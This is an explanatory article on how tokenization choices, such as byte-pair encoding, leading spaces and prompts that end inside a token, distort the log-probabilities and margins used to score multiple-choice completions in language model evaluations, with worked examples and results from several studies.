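# How Tokenization Distorts the Probabilities That Language Models Assign to Candidate Completions

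## How a language model scores a candidate completion

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Most people use these models to write, which the program does by repeatedly drawing a next piece and appending it. The probabilities can also be used to calculate how likely a fixed piece of text is to follow a given prompt. This fixed text is called a candidate completion, or an option when there are several. Researchers often compare the probabilities of two options, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, to measure a model's disposition, meaning its tendency to favour one kind of answer over another.

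A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens and only indirectly to text. A token is a chunk of text, often a word together with the space before it. A tokenizer encodes text by cutting it into tokens and decodes tokens by joining them back into text. The same text can be cut in different places, and the probability changes with the cuts. So a difference in probability between two completions may come partly from the model's tendency to favor one and partly from where the cuts fall. Separating the two requires following the calculation from the beginning.

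### Tokens and byte-pair encoding

A model computes with numbers, so each token has a number, and the full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide from a team at the AI company Hugging Face, describes the problems with two obvious ways to build this list. Numbering single characters loses the connection between related words such as "similar", "dissimilar" and "similarity". Numbering whole words also loses it, and leaves newly coined words without a number. Modern vocabularies therefore consist mostly of words and parts of words. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) lists vocabulary sizes of about 130,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3, 200,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 250,000 for Google's Gemma.

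The usual way to choose which parts of words become tokens is byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to text, and *LLBPE* (2026) describes it as the most widely used method in modern models. The procedure starts with single bytes, which in plain English text are single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, updates the counts and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

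Suppose, to invent a tiny sample, that the text contains "the" five times, "hen" three times and "then" twice. Three rounds go like this, with a dot marking each boundary between tokens:

| Round | Most frequent pair | Count | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | t·h·e, h·e·n, t·h·e·n |
| 1 | h + e | 10 | t·he, he·n, t·he·n |
| 2 | t + he | 7 | the, he·n, the·n |
| 3 | he + n | 3 | the, hen, the·n |

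To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the learned merges in the order it learned them. It always encodes "then" as the·n, because "t + he" comes before "he + n" and leaves no "he" for that later merge. The vocabulary also contains "t" and "hen", which together spell "then", but this tokenizer will never encode the word that way.

Without restrictions, byte-pair encoding merges across spaces and makes tokens out of common phrases and even sentences (*Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*, 2024). Designers therefore add a step called pretokenization, in which a fixed text-matching pattern (a regex) splits the text into chunks of roughly a word each before any merging. Merges happen only inside a chunk, so learned tokens "never cross a regex split point" (*TokEval*, 2026).

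Where the pattern cuts the text determines how the tokenizer handles spaces. The 2015 method added a special symbol to the end of each word. Tokenizers in the style of OpenAI's GPT models instead cut before the whitespace, so "the old cat" becomes "the", " old" and " cat". *Pruned BPE* (2026) calls this the common convention, and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes whitespace as joining the following word. If every space were its own token, ordinary English would need nearly twice as many tokens. With the space attached, a decoder can recover the text exactly by joining the tokens.

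A word with a space before it and the same word without one are separate entries in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, " one" is token 530 and "one" is token 505, as an example in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) shows. The model has to learn from data alone that the two are related.

The convention has exceptions. The pattern in *Pruned BPE* keeps tabs, line breaks and runs of several spaces as separate chunks to preserve the layout of program code. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a token can span several words. Liu and colleagues propose a tokenizer that starts allowing tokens to cross spaces halfway through its training, so it can encode "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." in 7 tokens, while ordinary byte-pair encoding needs 13. Most of what follows assumes ordinary byte-pair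 encoding.

### From token probabilities to a margin

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which are the probabilities of the next token. The probability of a longer sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it, by the chain rule of probability.

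Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so evaluators add logarithms instead. If x is the tokenized prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₘ are the m tokens of the candidate completion, the usual score is

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* how their widely used evaluation library scores a completion. The library joins the prompt's tokens to the completion's m tokens, drops the last one because nothing after it needs predicting, and runs the model once. One run is enough because the model returns a next-token distribution at every input position, and the distributions at the last m positions predict the completion's m tokens. The library adds up the log-probabilities that these distributions assign to those tokens.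 It does this for each option and takes the one with the highest sum as the model's answer.

When a comparison is used to measure a model's dispositions, it matters both which of two options is more probable and by how much. The margin is the log-probability of one option minus that of the other after the same prompt. With natural logarithms, the margin is measured in nats, and a margin of 0.69 nats means that one option is about twice as probable as the other.

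This example uses made-up numbers. The prompt is "The clerk had deleted the file. Asked about it, he said:". The honest completion is " I deleted it" and the dishonest one is " I kept it". Each is three tokens long.

| | Honest: " I deleted it" | Dishonest: " I kept it" |
|---|---|---|
| P(" I") | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| P(" deleted") or P(" kept"), given " I" | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| P(" it"), given the words before | 0.50 | 0.40 |
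| Product | 0.0150 | 0.0048 |
| Sum of natural logarithms | −1.204 − 2.303 − 0.693 = −4.200 | −1.204 − 3.219 − 0.916 = −5.339 |

The honest option's margin is −4.200 − (−5.339) = 1.139 nats. Since e^1.139 is about 3.1, the honest option is roughly three times as probable as the dishonest one. If the clerk could say only these two things, the honest one would have a probability of 76%.

Together the two options hold about 2% of the probability, and the margin carries no information about the completions that make up the other 98%. Open Evals makes a related point about multiple-choice scoring, which can credit a model with an answer even if the model, writing freely, would have produced something that is not on the list. The margin is also just 1.14 nats, so a tokenization artifact that took that much off the honest option and left the other unchanged would erase it, and a larger one would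 make the clerk appear dishonest.

### Why evaluators score base models this way

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict text but not yet trained to follow instructions or act as an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if the page were an exam. Its free-form answers are a poor guide to what it has learned. One motivation for multiple-choice tests in *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, is that tasks requiring the model to write tend to provide less useful signals early in training and for smaller base models.

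Scoring avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what the model would generate. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so every token, and therefore every text, has some probability after any prompt. *Log-Probability Evaluation*, a page in NVIDIA's software documentation, recommends the method for base models because they don't need to be able to follow instructions, and adds that the results are reproducible, since the method involves no random sampling. Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces do not return the log-probabilities that this kind of scoring needs, so in practice it is mostly limited to models whose weights anyone can download.

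An evaluator can score either the label of each option or its text. Gu and colleagues give the example of a question about what the Earth's core mainly consists of. In label scoring, the prompt lists the options as A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma and D. quartz, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters. In text scoring, which the literature calls the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" as continuations. Text scoring doesn't suit options like "none of the above", which make no sense without the list.

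The choice between text scoring and label scoring can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. In tests by Biderman and colleagues, GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model from the research group EleutherAI, answered 72.4% of a set of easy grade-school science questions correctly with text scoring and 26.5% with a label format. Nearly all the questions have four options, so the second figure is about what guessing would give. Mistral-7B, a later model, did better with labels on the harder questions from the same collection, scoring 72.4% with labels and 50.1% with texts. Label scoring can also start to work partway through a single model's training. Gu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-7B-0424 at points throughout its training, using MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its label scores stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens of training, while its text scores were already informative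 before then.

If a weak base model gives "A" (the honest answer) and "B" (the dishonest one) nearly equal probability, the most likely reason is that it can't yet use lettered lists, so the result is very weak evidence about its honesty. Scoring the text of each answer is safer for such a model. But a written-out answer is usually several tokens, whereas a label is normally one, so text scoring is exposed to most of the distortions that tokenization can cause. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes the best known of these, which is that longer options tend to have lower summed log-probabilities. The unadjusted score therefore favors short options, and evaluators often divide by length to compensate.

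### One string, many tokenizations

The formula above takes the tokens y₁ to yₘ as given, although the same text can usually be spelled with other tokens. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, use a vocabulary of six tokens to show it: a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. With these, the string "cab" has four tokenizations:

- cab
- ca·b
- c·ab
- c·a·b

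A model can write the string "cab" as any of four token sequences: cab, ca·b, c·ab or c·a·b. Each sequence has its own chain-rule product. The probability of ca·b is the probability of "ca" after the prompt times the probability of "b" after the prompt and "ca", and this need not equal the probability of the single token "cab". The string's probability is the sum over all four sequences. The usual score counts only one of them, so it can understate the string's probability but never overstate it.

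Real vocabularies allow far more tokenizations. In GPT-2 the short string "Hello, world" has 78, according to Vieira and colleagues, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text. The tokenizer always produces the same one for the same text. That sequence is the canonical tokenization, and every other sequence that decodes to the same text is non-canonical. A sequence is canonical if decoding it and encoding the result gives back the same tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "the" as a single token, so t·he is non-canonical. The canonical tokenization isn't always the one a person would guess. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "Thing" as T·hing, so Th·ing is non-canonical.

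Developers tokenize the whole corpus before training, so non-canonical sequences never occur in the training data, however large the corpus, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) stresses. The model still gives these sequences some probability, because softmax never assigns zero, though the amount is usually small for ordinary text. The greater danger is that an evaluator can easily feed the model a non-canonical sequence without noticing. Biderman and colleagues warn that tokenizing a prompt and an answer separately and then joining them may not produce the tokens that were most common in training. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) studies how well models handle such input.

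The score can go wrong in four places. The first is the leading space, because " Yes" and "Yes" are different tokens and the evaluator must decide which one is the answer. The second is the end of the prompt, which may fall in the middle of a chunk that the tokenizer would have kept whole in the joined text. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) builds its test cases from such prompts. The third is the completion's length and end. Each additional token multiplies the probability by another factor below one, and the sum of log-probabilities stops at the option's last token, so it measures how probable it is that the continuation begins with the option, whatever comes next. The fourth is the choice of tokenization, because the score uses one of the many token sequences that spell the same words.

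## The space before the answer

Many multiple-choice prompts end with "Answer:", and the evaluator then compares the probabilities of the option letters. A space normally separates the colon from the letter, and the evaluator has to put it either at the end of the prompt or at the start of each option. The text is the same either way, but in the tokenizer for Meta's Llama 3.1 models, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423.

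| Convention | Prompt ends with | Last tokens the model reads | Token the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate space | "Answer: " | "Answer", ":", " " | "D" (35) |
| Joined space | "Answer:" | "Answer", ":" | " D" (423) |

### The case for each convention

The argument for the separate space is that the evaluator then scores the same token that the prompt used as the label. Each option begins a new line, so the label in "D. Oxide" has no space before it and the tokenizer encodes it as token 35.

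*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) measures this match by comparing the embeddings of letter tokens in Llama 3.1, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The similarity score is 1 for identical embeddings. If the prompt's label is "A", the token "A" has a similarity of 1 to it and "B" has 0.33. With joined spaces, " A" has a similarity of 0.60 to the label and " B" has 0.22. The right letter therefore scores about 0.7 higher than the wrong one without the space and 0.4 higher with it, and the larger gap might help a model choose when two options are close.

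The argument for joining the space to the answer letter is that the tokenizer does the same. It splits the text "Answer: D" into "Answer", ":" and " D", so " D" is the token that followed such a colon in the training data.

Researchers have not settled on either convention. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the separate space in several earlier papers, including work that gave opinion surveys to models, and the joined space in others, including the paper that introduced MMLU. Lighteval, an evaluation library from Hugging Face, treats the space differently depending on the dataset. Two published scores may therefore come from different conventions as well as different models.

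Gu and colleagues avoid the dilemma by putting a space before every label in the list. The options become " A. basalt", " B. iron" and so on, so the token " A" appears both as the label and as the answer.

### Fifteen models on six datasets

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran 15 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, under both conventions. Their main benchmark was MMLU, which has 14,042 questions from 57 fields. They scored the option letters and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one across the options. They used McNemar's test to check whether a difference in accuracy was more than chance. The test leaves out questions that a model gets right under both conventions or wrong under both, and checks whether the questions it gets right only with the joined space significantly outnumber those it gets right only with the separate space.

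Accuracy on MMLU rose with the joined space for all 15 models, and the rise was significant for 13 of them. These are some of the results, in percent, without example questions in the prompt:

| Model | Separate space | Joined space | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.46 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82 | 74.62 | 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.31 |
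| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 0.11 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the largest gain of the 15, and the median gain is 0.74 points. GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older base model, had a significant gain, from 23.65% to 24.39%, but it means little because guessing among four options gives 25%.

The top of the ranking changes too. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct leads Qwen 2.5 72B by 0.38 points with the separate space and trails it by 0.64 points with the joined one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues present this as a warning about leaderboards, which is fair, but both leads are narrow. A score near 82% on this many questions has a standard error of about 0.3 points, and the significance tests compare the two conventions within a model, not one model with another. It is safer to conclude that the space can reverse the order of nearly tied models.

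They then repeated the comparison on five other datasets: two sets of grade-school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), OpenbookQA (also science), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene) and TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions). Across the 75 pairs of model and dataset, accuracy rose with the joined space in 74 and stayed the same in one. The median gain was 1.2 points, and only six gains were above 5 points.

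The largest gain is 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The text of *Mind the Gap* places it on HellaSwag, but the full results table in its appendix shows that model rising from 76.7% to 78.0% on HellaSwag and from 63.3% to 75.0% on TruthfulQA. The table is more detailed, so the gain is most likely on TruthfulQA. Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, also gained 9.8 points on TruthfulQA, from 57.6% to 67.4%. Most models moved much less, with a median gain of 1.9 points. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so 11.7 points is about 96 of them.

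TruthfulQA is the closest of the six datasets to a test of honesty, and the space changes how much post-training appears to improve truthfulness. With the separate space, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scores 16.0 points higher than its base model (73.6% against 57.6%). With the joined space, the gap is 8.4 points (75.8% against 67.4%), about half as large. The instruction-tuned models also received a message telling them to answer in the format "Answer: X", which may partly explain why the instruction-tuned model was less sensitive to the space.

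Base models were more sensitive in most cases. The study includes base and instruction-tuned versions of four models, and on MMLU the base version gained more in three of the four pairs. The difference was extreme for Gemma 3 4B on HellaSwag, where the base model gained 9.6 points and the instruction-tuned one 0.5. But for Llama 3.1 8B on the same dataset, the instruction-tuned model gained more, 7.9 points against 6.0.

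### Effects on the model's confidence

Accuracy changes only when a different letter comes out on top. A margin can move a long way without that happening, so accuracy alone may miss part of the effect on a measured disposition. The calibration results are informative here. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its chosen answer a probability of 70%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted the questions into 10 bins by the model's confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of questions:

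ECE = Σ (questions in bin / all questions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

On MMLU, the joined space reduced the error for 12 of the 15 models, including Llama 3.1 8B (from 2.58 to 0.50 points) and Gemma 3 4B (from 7.40 to 1.74). The researchers repeatedly resampled the questions with replacement and recomputed the differences, and found that ten of the 12 reductions were significant. The error rose for the other three models, most clearly for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, from 3.91 to 4.87.

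A margin compares the same probabilities that lead to these errors, so the space probably also shifts many margins without changing the preferred answer. The study doesn't report these shifts.

### Why the joined space usually wins

The most likely explanation is that the separate space creates a token sequence that did not appear in the model's training data. The tokenizer attaches a space to the word after it, so a space token stands alone only in certain places, such as before a digit, in a run of several spaces or at the end of a text. A lone space followed by the token "D" is a non-canonical way to write " D", so the model has to generalize from other contexts to score it. *Are you going to finish that?* studies the broader problem, in which the end of the prompt forces a token boundary that biases the prediction.

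Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer this reasoning as a motivation for the joined space and do not test it directly, but some of their results bear on it. They tried several other prompts with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU:

| Prompt | Separate space | Joined space | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.46 |
| Five solved examples first | 63.90 | 65.78 | 1.88 |
| Written reasoning before the answer | 69.64 | 70.11 | 0.47 |
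| Space before each listed label | 61.89 | 63.25 | 1.36 |
| Labels in parentheses | 62.07 | 64.18 | 2.11 |
| Options before the question | 44.52 | 48.02 | 3.50 |
| Numbers as labels | 62.21 | 62.21 | 0.00 |

The original prompt and the prompt with a space before each listed label together test the matching argument. The joined space does better than the separate space with both lists, while the matching argument predicts this for the spaced list and the opposite for the original list. The joined space even does slightly better with the original list, where it doesn't match the labels (63.93%), than with the spaced list, where it does (63.25%). This is one model on one dataset, but it suggests that the familiarity of the sequence matters more than the match between label and answer.

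In that test, the answers in the five solved examples were tokenized the same way as the answer to be scored, as a lone space followed by a letter. The gap still shrank only from 2.46 to 1.88 points, so a handful of examples doesn't undo what the model learned in pretraining.

When the model reasons in writing before it answers, the accuracy gain is no longer significant, although the calibration error still falls from 6.36 to 3.75. After that reasoning, most of the probability is on one letter, and a small distortion can't change which letter is most likely. The space should therefore matter most when a model is undecided, as it is on many questions about dispositions.

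Accuracy under a given convention varied by about 1 point across the original order of options and five random reorderings, while the joined space added 1.5 to 2.5 points for every order. Moving the options in front of the question lowered accuracy by about 16 points, far more than the space ever changed it on MMLU. The joined space also helped outside English, raising Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 2.3 to 4.3 points on MMLU in Spanish, German, French, Hindi and Chinese.

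### Digits, words and tokenizers that add a space

Numeric labels showed no difference because Llama 3.1's tokenizer never joins a space to a digit. It encodes " 1" as a space token followed by "1". The model reads the same tokens whether the evaluator counts the space as part of the prompt or the answer, and the score comes from the digit in both cases.

This immunity doesn't protect an evaluator who keeps the space with the answer and scores only the first token of each option. That token is always the space, so every option gets the same probability. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring the Wrong Question* that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoid this by scoring the last token. Numbers also aren't immune with every tokenizer. According to Gu and colleagues, the tokenizer of OLMo, a family of open models, keeps " 7" as a single token, so an evaluator using OLMo faces the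 same choice for digits as for letters.

Words behave like letters, so the evaluator has to choose between " Yes" and "Yes" too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only letters and digits, so their figures don't say how much a misplaced space costs when the answers are words. The worst mistake is easy to illustrate, though, with invented numbers. Suppose that after "Did the clerk delete the file? Answer:" a model gives these probabilities:

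| | With the space | Without the space |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.0004 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.0002 |

The margin of yes over no is 0.69 nats in both columns. If a list of options mistakenly pairs " Yes" with "No", the margin is the logarithm of 0.40/0.0002, or 7.6 nats. If it pairs "Yes" with " No", the margin is −6.2 nats. The model's prediction about the clerk is the same in all these cases. This mistake can be easy to miss in a long list of answer pairs, particularly if a script has stripped the spaces from some of them.

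Some tokenizers make this mistake harder to see by adding a space automatically. Gu and colleagues report that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models puts a space before the first word of any text. (Llama 3.1, which has separate tokens for "D" and " D", doesn't need one.) If an evaluator encodes "D" alone with such a tokenizer, the result is the token for " D". If the evaluator types the space as well, the result contains one space too many. In both cases, the tokens for an option encoded alone can differ from the tokens for the same option after the prompt.

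Guo and colleagues ran into a related problem when they asked several models to choose a number from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, all five options begin with the same token, so the first token's probability can't be used to compare them. To avoid this, they encode each option as a continuation of the actual prompt and check that the tokens being compared are different.

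Encoding the whole text also gives the right token when the answer should have no leading space. In the chat format of the Qwen3 models, the assistant's turn opens with a line break and the reply follows with no space, so the canonical token is "A". Guo and colleagues scored both "A" and " A" for three Qwen3 models on 240 reading passages each. The two versions chose the same option on 96.25% to 98.33% of the passages, so the space changed the answer on 4 to 9 passages per model. Wherever the researchers could read an answer from the model's own output, it agreed with the version without the space.

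The rule for both cases is to write out the prompt and answer as they would appear on the page, encode them together, and score the tokens after the prompt. This gives " D" for "Answer: D" and "D" when the answer follows a line break.

### Prompts with a space too many or too few

A misplaced space can also change what a model writes, not only how it ranks the options. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, compared ways of testing 95 models on multiple-choice questions. Their prompt for base models ended with a phrase asking for the letter of the correct answer, followed by a colon. In early trials they added a space after the colon, and several base models had trouble with it, often producing the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text. The instruction-tuned models handled it. They then removed the space from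 all their prompts, so they give no counts and don't name the models.

This observation fits the explanation above. If a space token tends to stand alone at the very end of a text, a base model that reads one may predict that the text is over. This mechanism is a guess, but base models do stop early after other endings that look final. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) describes coding prompts that ended with the closing marks of a code block. Base models often returned nothing, and the researchers had to strip the marks by hand.

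A missing space can also distort the probabilities. The chat templates of the Mistral and Falcon model families omit the separator between the prompt and the reply, so a whitespace token tends to come first, where an evaluator expects the answer. Guo and colleagues gave Mistral a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of a hundred readers would get it right. With the template unchanged, the most probable first token was an answer letter on 30 of 64 items, as if the model were answering the quoted question. With a single space added at the end, this happened on 1 of 64. The added space helped because the template had omitted one that belonged there.

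The margin between the options doesn't reveal any of these failures. If the end-of-sequence token has 95% of the probability after a stray space, the evaluator can still divide what is left between "A" and "B" and get a number that looks normal. Guo and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the options' first tokens before comparing them, and treat a median sum below one half as a warning. This check is more useful for short labels, which should hold most of the probability, than for written-out answers, which hold little of it even when nothing is wrong.

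## Prompts that end in the middle of a token

The stray space in "Answer: " is one example of a wider problem. The tokenizer has to end a token wherever the evaluator ends the prompt, even if it would have put the characters on both sides in the same token in continuous text. This forced break can make the right continuation thousands of times less probable. Researchers call this the prompt boundary problem, the partial token problem or tokenization bias.

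### Two definitions

*Are you going to finish that?* defines the problem by comparing tokens. Encoding the prompt and the completion separately and then joining the tokens gives the kind of sequence that the model saw in training only if

encode(prompt) + encode(completion) = encode(prompt + completion)

The plus sign joins two lists of tokens on the left and two pieces of text on the right. When the equation fails, the joined text usually contains a token that covers characters on both sides of the boundary. The two sides of the equation are then different tokenizations of the same text, and the model can give them very different probabilities.

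The study's example uses Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The prompt is " natural language processin" and the completion is "g".

| Encoding | Tokens | Probability of the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Joined text | " natural", " language", " processing" | 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Prompt and completion separately | " natural", " language", " process", "in", "g" | 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The first probability is about 30 million times the second, a difference of 17.2 nats. An evaluator's score covers only the completion, so it would include just part of this difference. The model gives "g" a probability of 0.002 after this prompt, a log probability of −6.2 nats. The other 11 nats come from the prompt, because " process" followed by "in" is already an improbable way to continue " natural language". Almost any reader would finish the word with "g", so the correct score is close to zero and the measured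 one is about 6 nats too low.

Vieira and colleagues define the problem by comparing probabilities. Take two continuations that start with the same characters, such as " one" and " ills", which both start with a space. If the model assigned probabilities to characters, the chain rule would give

P(" one" | prompt) = P(" " | prompt) × P("one" | prompt + " ")

and the same for " ills". The factor for the space is the same in both equations, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. Moving the space from the continuations into the prompt should therefore leave their relative probability, and so the margin between them, unchanged. If it doesn't, there is a prompt boundary problem.

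Adding a space to the end of a prompt can stop GPT-2 from completing a proverb. Given an opening quotation mark followed by "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 assigns " one" a probability of 0.98 and continues with "one-eyed man is king". If a space is added to the end, that space becomes the prompt's last token, and the proverb must continue with the token "one", without a leading space. GPT-2 gives that token a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 14.5 nats lower. The most probable token is instead "ills", and GPT-2 continues with "ills of the world are seen".

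These figures also imply that a single space lowers the margin of "one" over "ills" from at least 3.9 nats to at most −3.7 nats. Before the change, everything other than " one" shares 2% of the probability, so " one" is at least 49 times as probable as " ills". After it, "ills" is the most probable of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, so its probability is at least 1 in 50,257, which is 40 times that of "one".

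The definition by Vieira and colleagues is more useful for measuring dispositions. A forced break that made two options less probable by the same factor would violate the equation between token sequences but leave the margin between the options unchanged. The margin changes when the break affects one option more than the other.

### Why the break changes the prediction

The model learns from text that the tokenizer has already split into tokens. In that text, " processing" is always a single token, so "g" never follows the tokens " process" and "in". A model that has learned this gives "g" a very low probability there, even though it would give the whole word a high probability. The position of a break is therefore evidence that the next characters don't complete a longer token, which is true in the training data but false when an evaluator made the break.

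*Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect in a language with two letters, A and B. The vocabulary has three tokens, "AA", "A" and "B", and the tokenizer reads from left to right, always taking the longest token that fits. It encodes AABABAAABAAB as AA·B·A·B·AA·A·B·AA·B. The token "A" appears only where the next letter is B, because the tokenizer would otherwise have used "AA".

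Suppose, for illustration, that an A is followed by another A 70% of the time and by a B 30% of the time. The margin of A over B after the prompt "A" should then be 0.85 nats. A perfectly trained model instead gives B a probability of 100% and A zero, because B always follows the token "A" in its training data. More data doesn't help, since the model has already learned its training data correctly.

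Phan and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly trained model assigns a probability of exactly zero to any token sequence that the tokenizer would never output. Real models don't reach zero, so the 0.002 for "g" is probably a result of imperfect training. The same reasoning explains the odd result with the proverb. After a lone space, both "one" and "ills" are non-canonical, because GPT-2's tokenizer would have attached the space to either word. Their order after the space therefore depends on two small leftover probabilities and is weak evidence of which word GPT-2 expects.

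Slides by Phan, Amos and colleagues for a 2025 conference talk give a code example, the prompt "def add5(aa): return 5+a", which stops halfway through the variable name "aa". The next character should be "a", but the model in the example gives it 0%. It gives 90% to a line break, which would end the function with an undefined variable, and 5% to "pple".

A model can often understand a prompt with unusual token breaks. According to *Are you going to finish that?*, earlier work found that models still recognise " cat" when the prompt contains it as separate letters. This doesn't solve the boundary problem, because there the non-canonical tokens are in the completion, which the model has to predict rather than read.

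### How often words and tokens disagree

Most demonstrations of the problem cut a word at an arbitrary letter, which few evaluators would do. *Are you going to finish that?* instead measures how often the problem arises when the prompt ends on a complete word. Its misalignment rate is the share of word ends that fall inside a token.

The researchers took 1,000 Chinese and 1,000 German Wikipedia entries and found the word ends with standard segmentation programs. For German, these include the ends of the smaller words inside a compound. *Eigelb* (egg yolk) consists of *Ei* (egg) and *gelb* (yellow), but one tokenizer cuts it as E·igel·b. For code, the researchers took 200 snippets in each of six programming languages and counted how often the end of a punctuation mark fell inside a token. These are some of the results, in percent:

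| Tokenizer | Chinese | German | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 14.1 | 3.4 | 25.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 68.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 18.1 | 5.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.4 | 4.4 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3 | 24.5 | 37.8 | 68.1 |
| Hunyuan | 24.9 | 37.2 | 66.3 |

The Chinese figures matter most for evaluators. A Chinese prompt that ends on a complete word has a chance of roughly one in seven to one in four of ending inside a token of the full text, depending on the tokenizer. A larger Chinese vocabulary doesn't reliably change this. Hunyuan, a Tencent model, has 45,131 Chinese tokens and Llama 3 has 4,301, but their rates are nearly equal. The German figures overstate the risk, since few prompts stop in the middle of a compound word. Code has the highest rates because tokenizers merge runs of punctuation, such as the "():" that ends the first line of many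 Python functions.

### How much probability the right continuation loses

To measure the damage, the researchers needed prompts with a known correct continuation. They asked each model to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and supplied the beginning of the repetition, which stopped at the end of a word but inside a token. The sentences came from a translation dataset and the code from a set of programming exercises. Each word end that fell inside a token was a separate test case.

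They compared this prompt with a shorter one that stopped just before the divided token. One Chinese example begins "它是一个群岛" ("It is an archipelago"), and the tokenizer treats "是一个" ("is an") as a single token. The first prompt ends with "它是" ("It is") and the second with "它" ("It"). The loss is the log-probability of the whole divided token after the second prompt minus the log-probability of the correct next token after the first. They also generated each model's most probable continuation and checked whether it was correct.

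| Model | Text | Test cases | Loss in nats | Correct, ending between tokens | Correct, ending inside a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Chinese | 2,304 | 7.49 | 93.9% | 15.4% |
| Hunyuan 4B (base) | Chinese | 3,551 | 7.04 | 94.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | German | 493 | 6.61 | 89.5% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | German | 513 | 4.18 | 88.4% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | German | 491 | 3.65 | 85.2% | 22.4% |
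| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 5,863 | 6.83 | 99.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B (base) | Code | 2,325 | 2.26 | 99.6% | 4.0% |

A loss of 7.49 nats makes the correct token about 1,800 times less probable. The paper describes the losses as at least two orders of magnitude, but that is too strong if its logarithms are natural, as its summary implies, because the correct token then becomes only about 38 times less probable for OLMo 2 in German and about 10 times for Gemma in code. Even the smallest of these losses is twice the 1.14-nat margin in the invented example of the clerk.

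If anything, the comparison understates the losses, because the prompt that ends inside a token contains one more word of the sentence, which should make the sentence easier to finish. But the test set contains only cases where a token spans the boundary, so the losses don't apply to an average prompt. In Chinese, for example, 14% to 25% of word ends fall inside a token.

The researchers repeated the test with translation and code-writing tasks, where more than one continuation can be right. The models found these tasks harder even when the prompt did not end inside a token. Qwen3-32B, for instance, continued 51.0% of the Chinese cases correctly from the shorter prompt and 16.0% from the one that ended inside a token. The losses were again mostly large, at 9.59 nats for Qwen3-32B on Chinese, but Gemma's loss on code was only 0.77 nats.

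Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and often did worse. The researchers suggest that a larger model has learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly and therefore gives "g" a lower probability after " process" and "in". They didn't test this explanation directly, but it agrees with the proof by Phan and colleagues, in which a perfect model is the most distorted.

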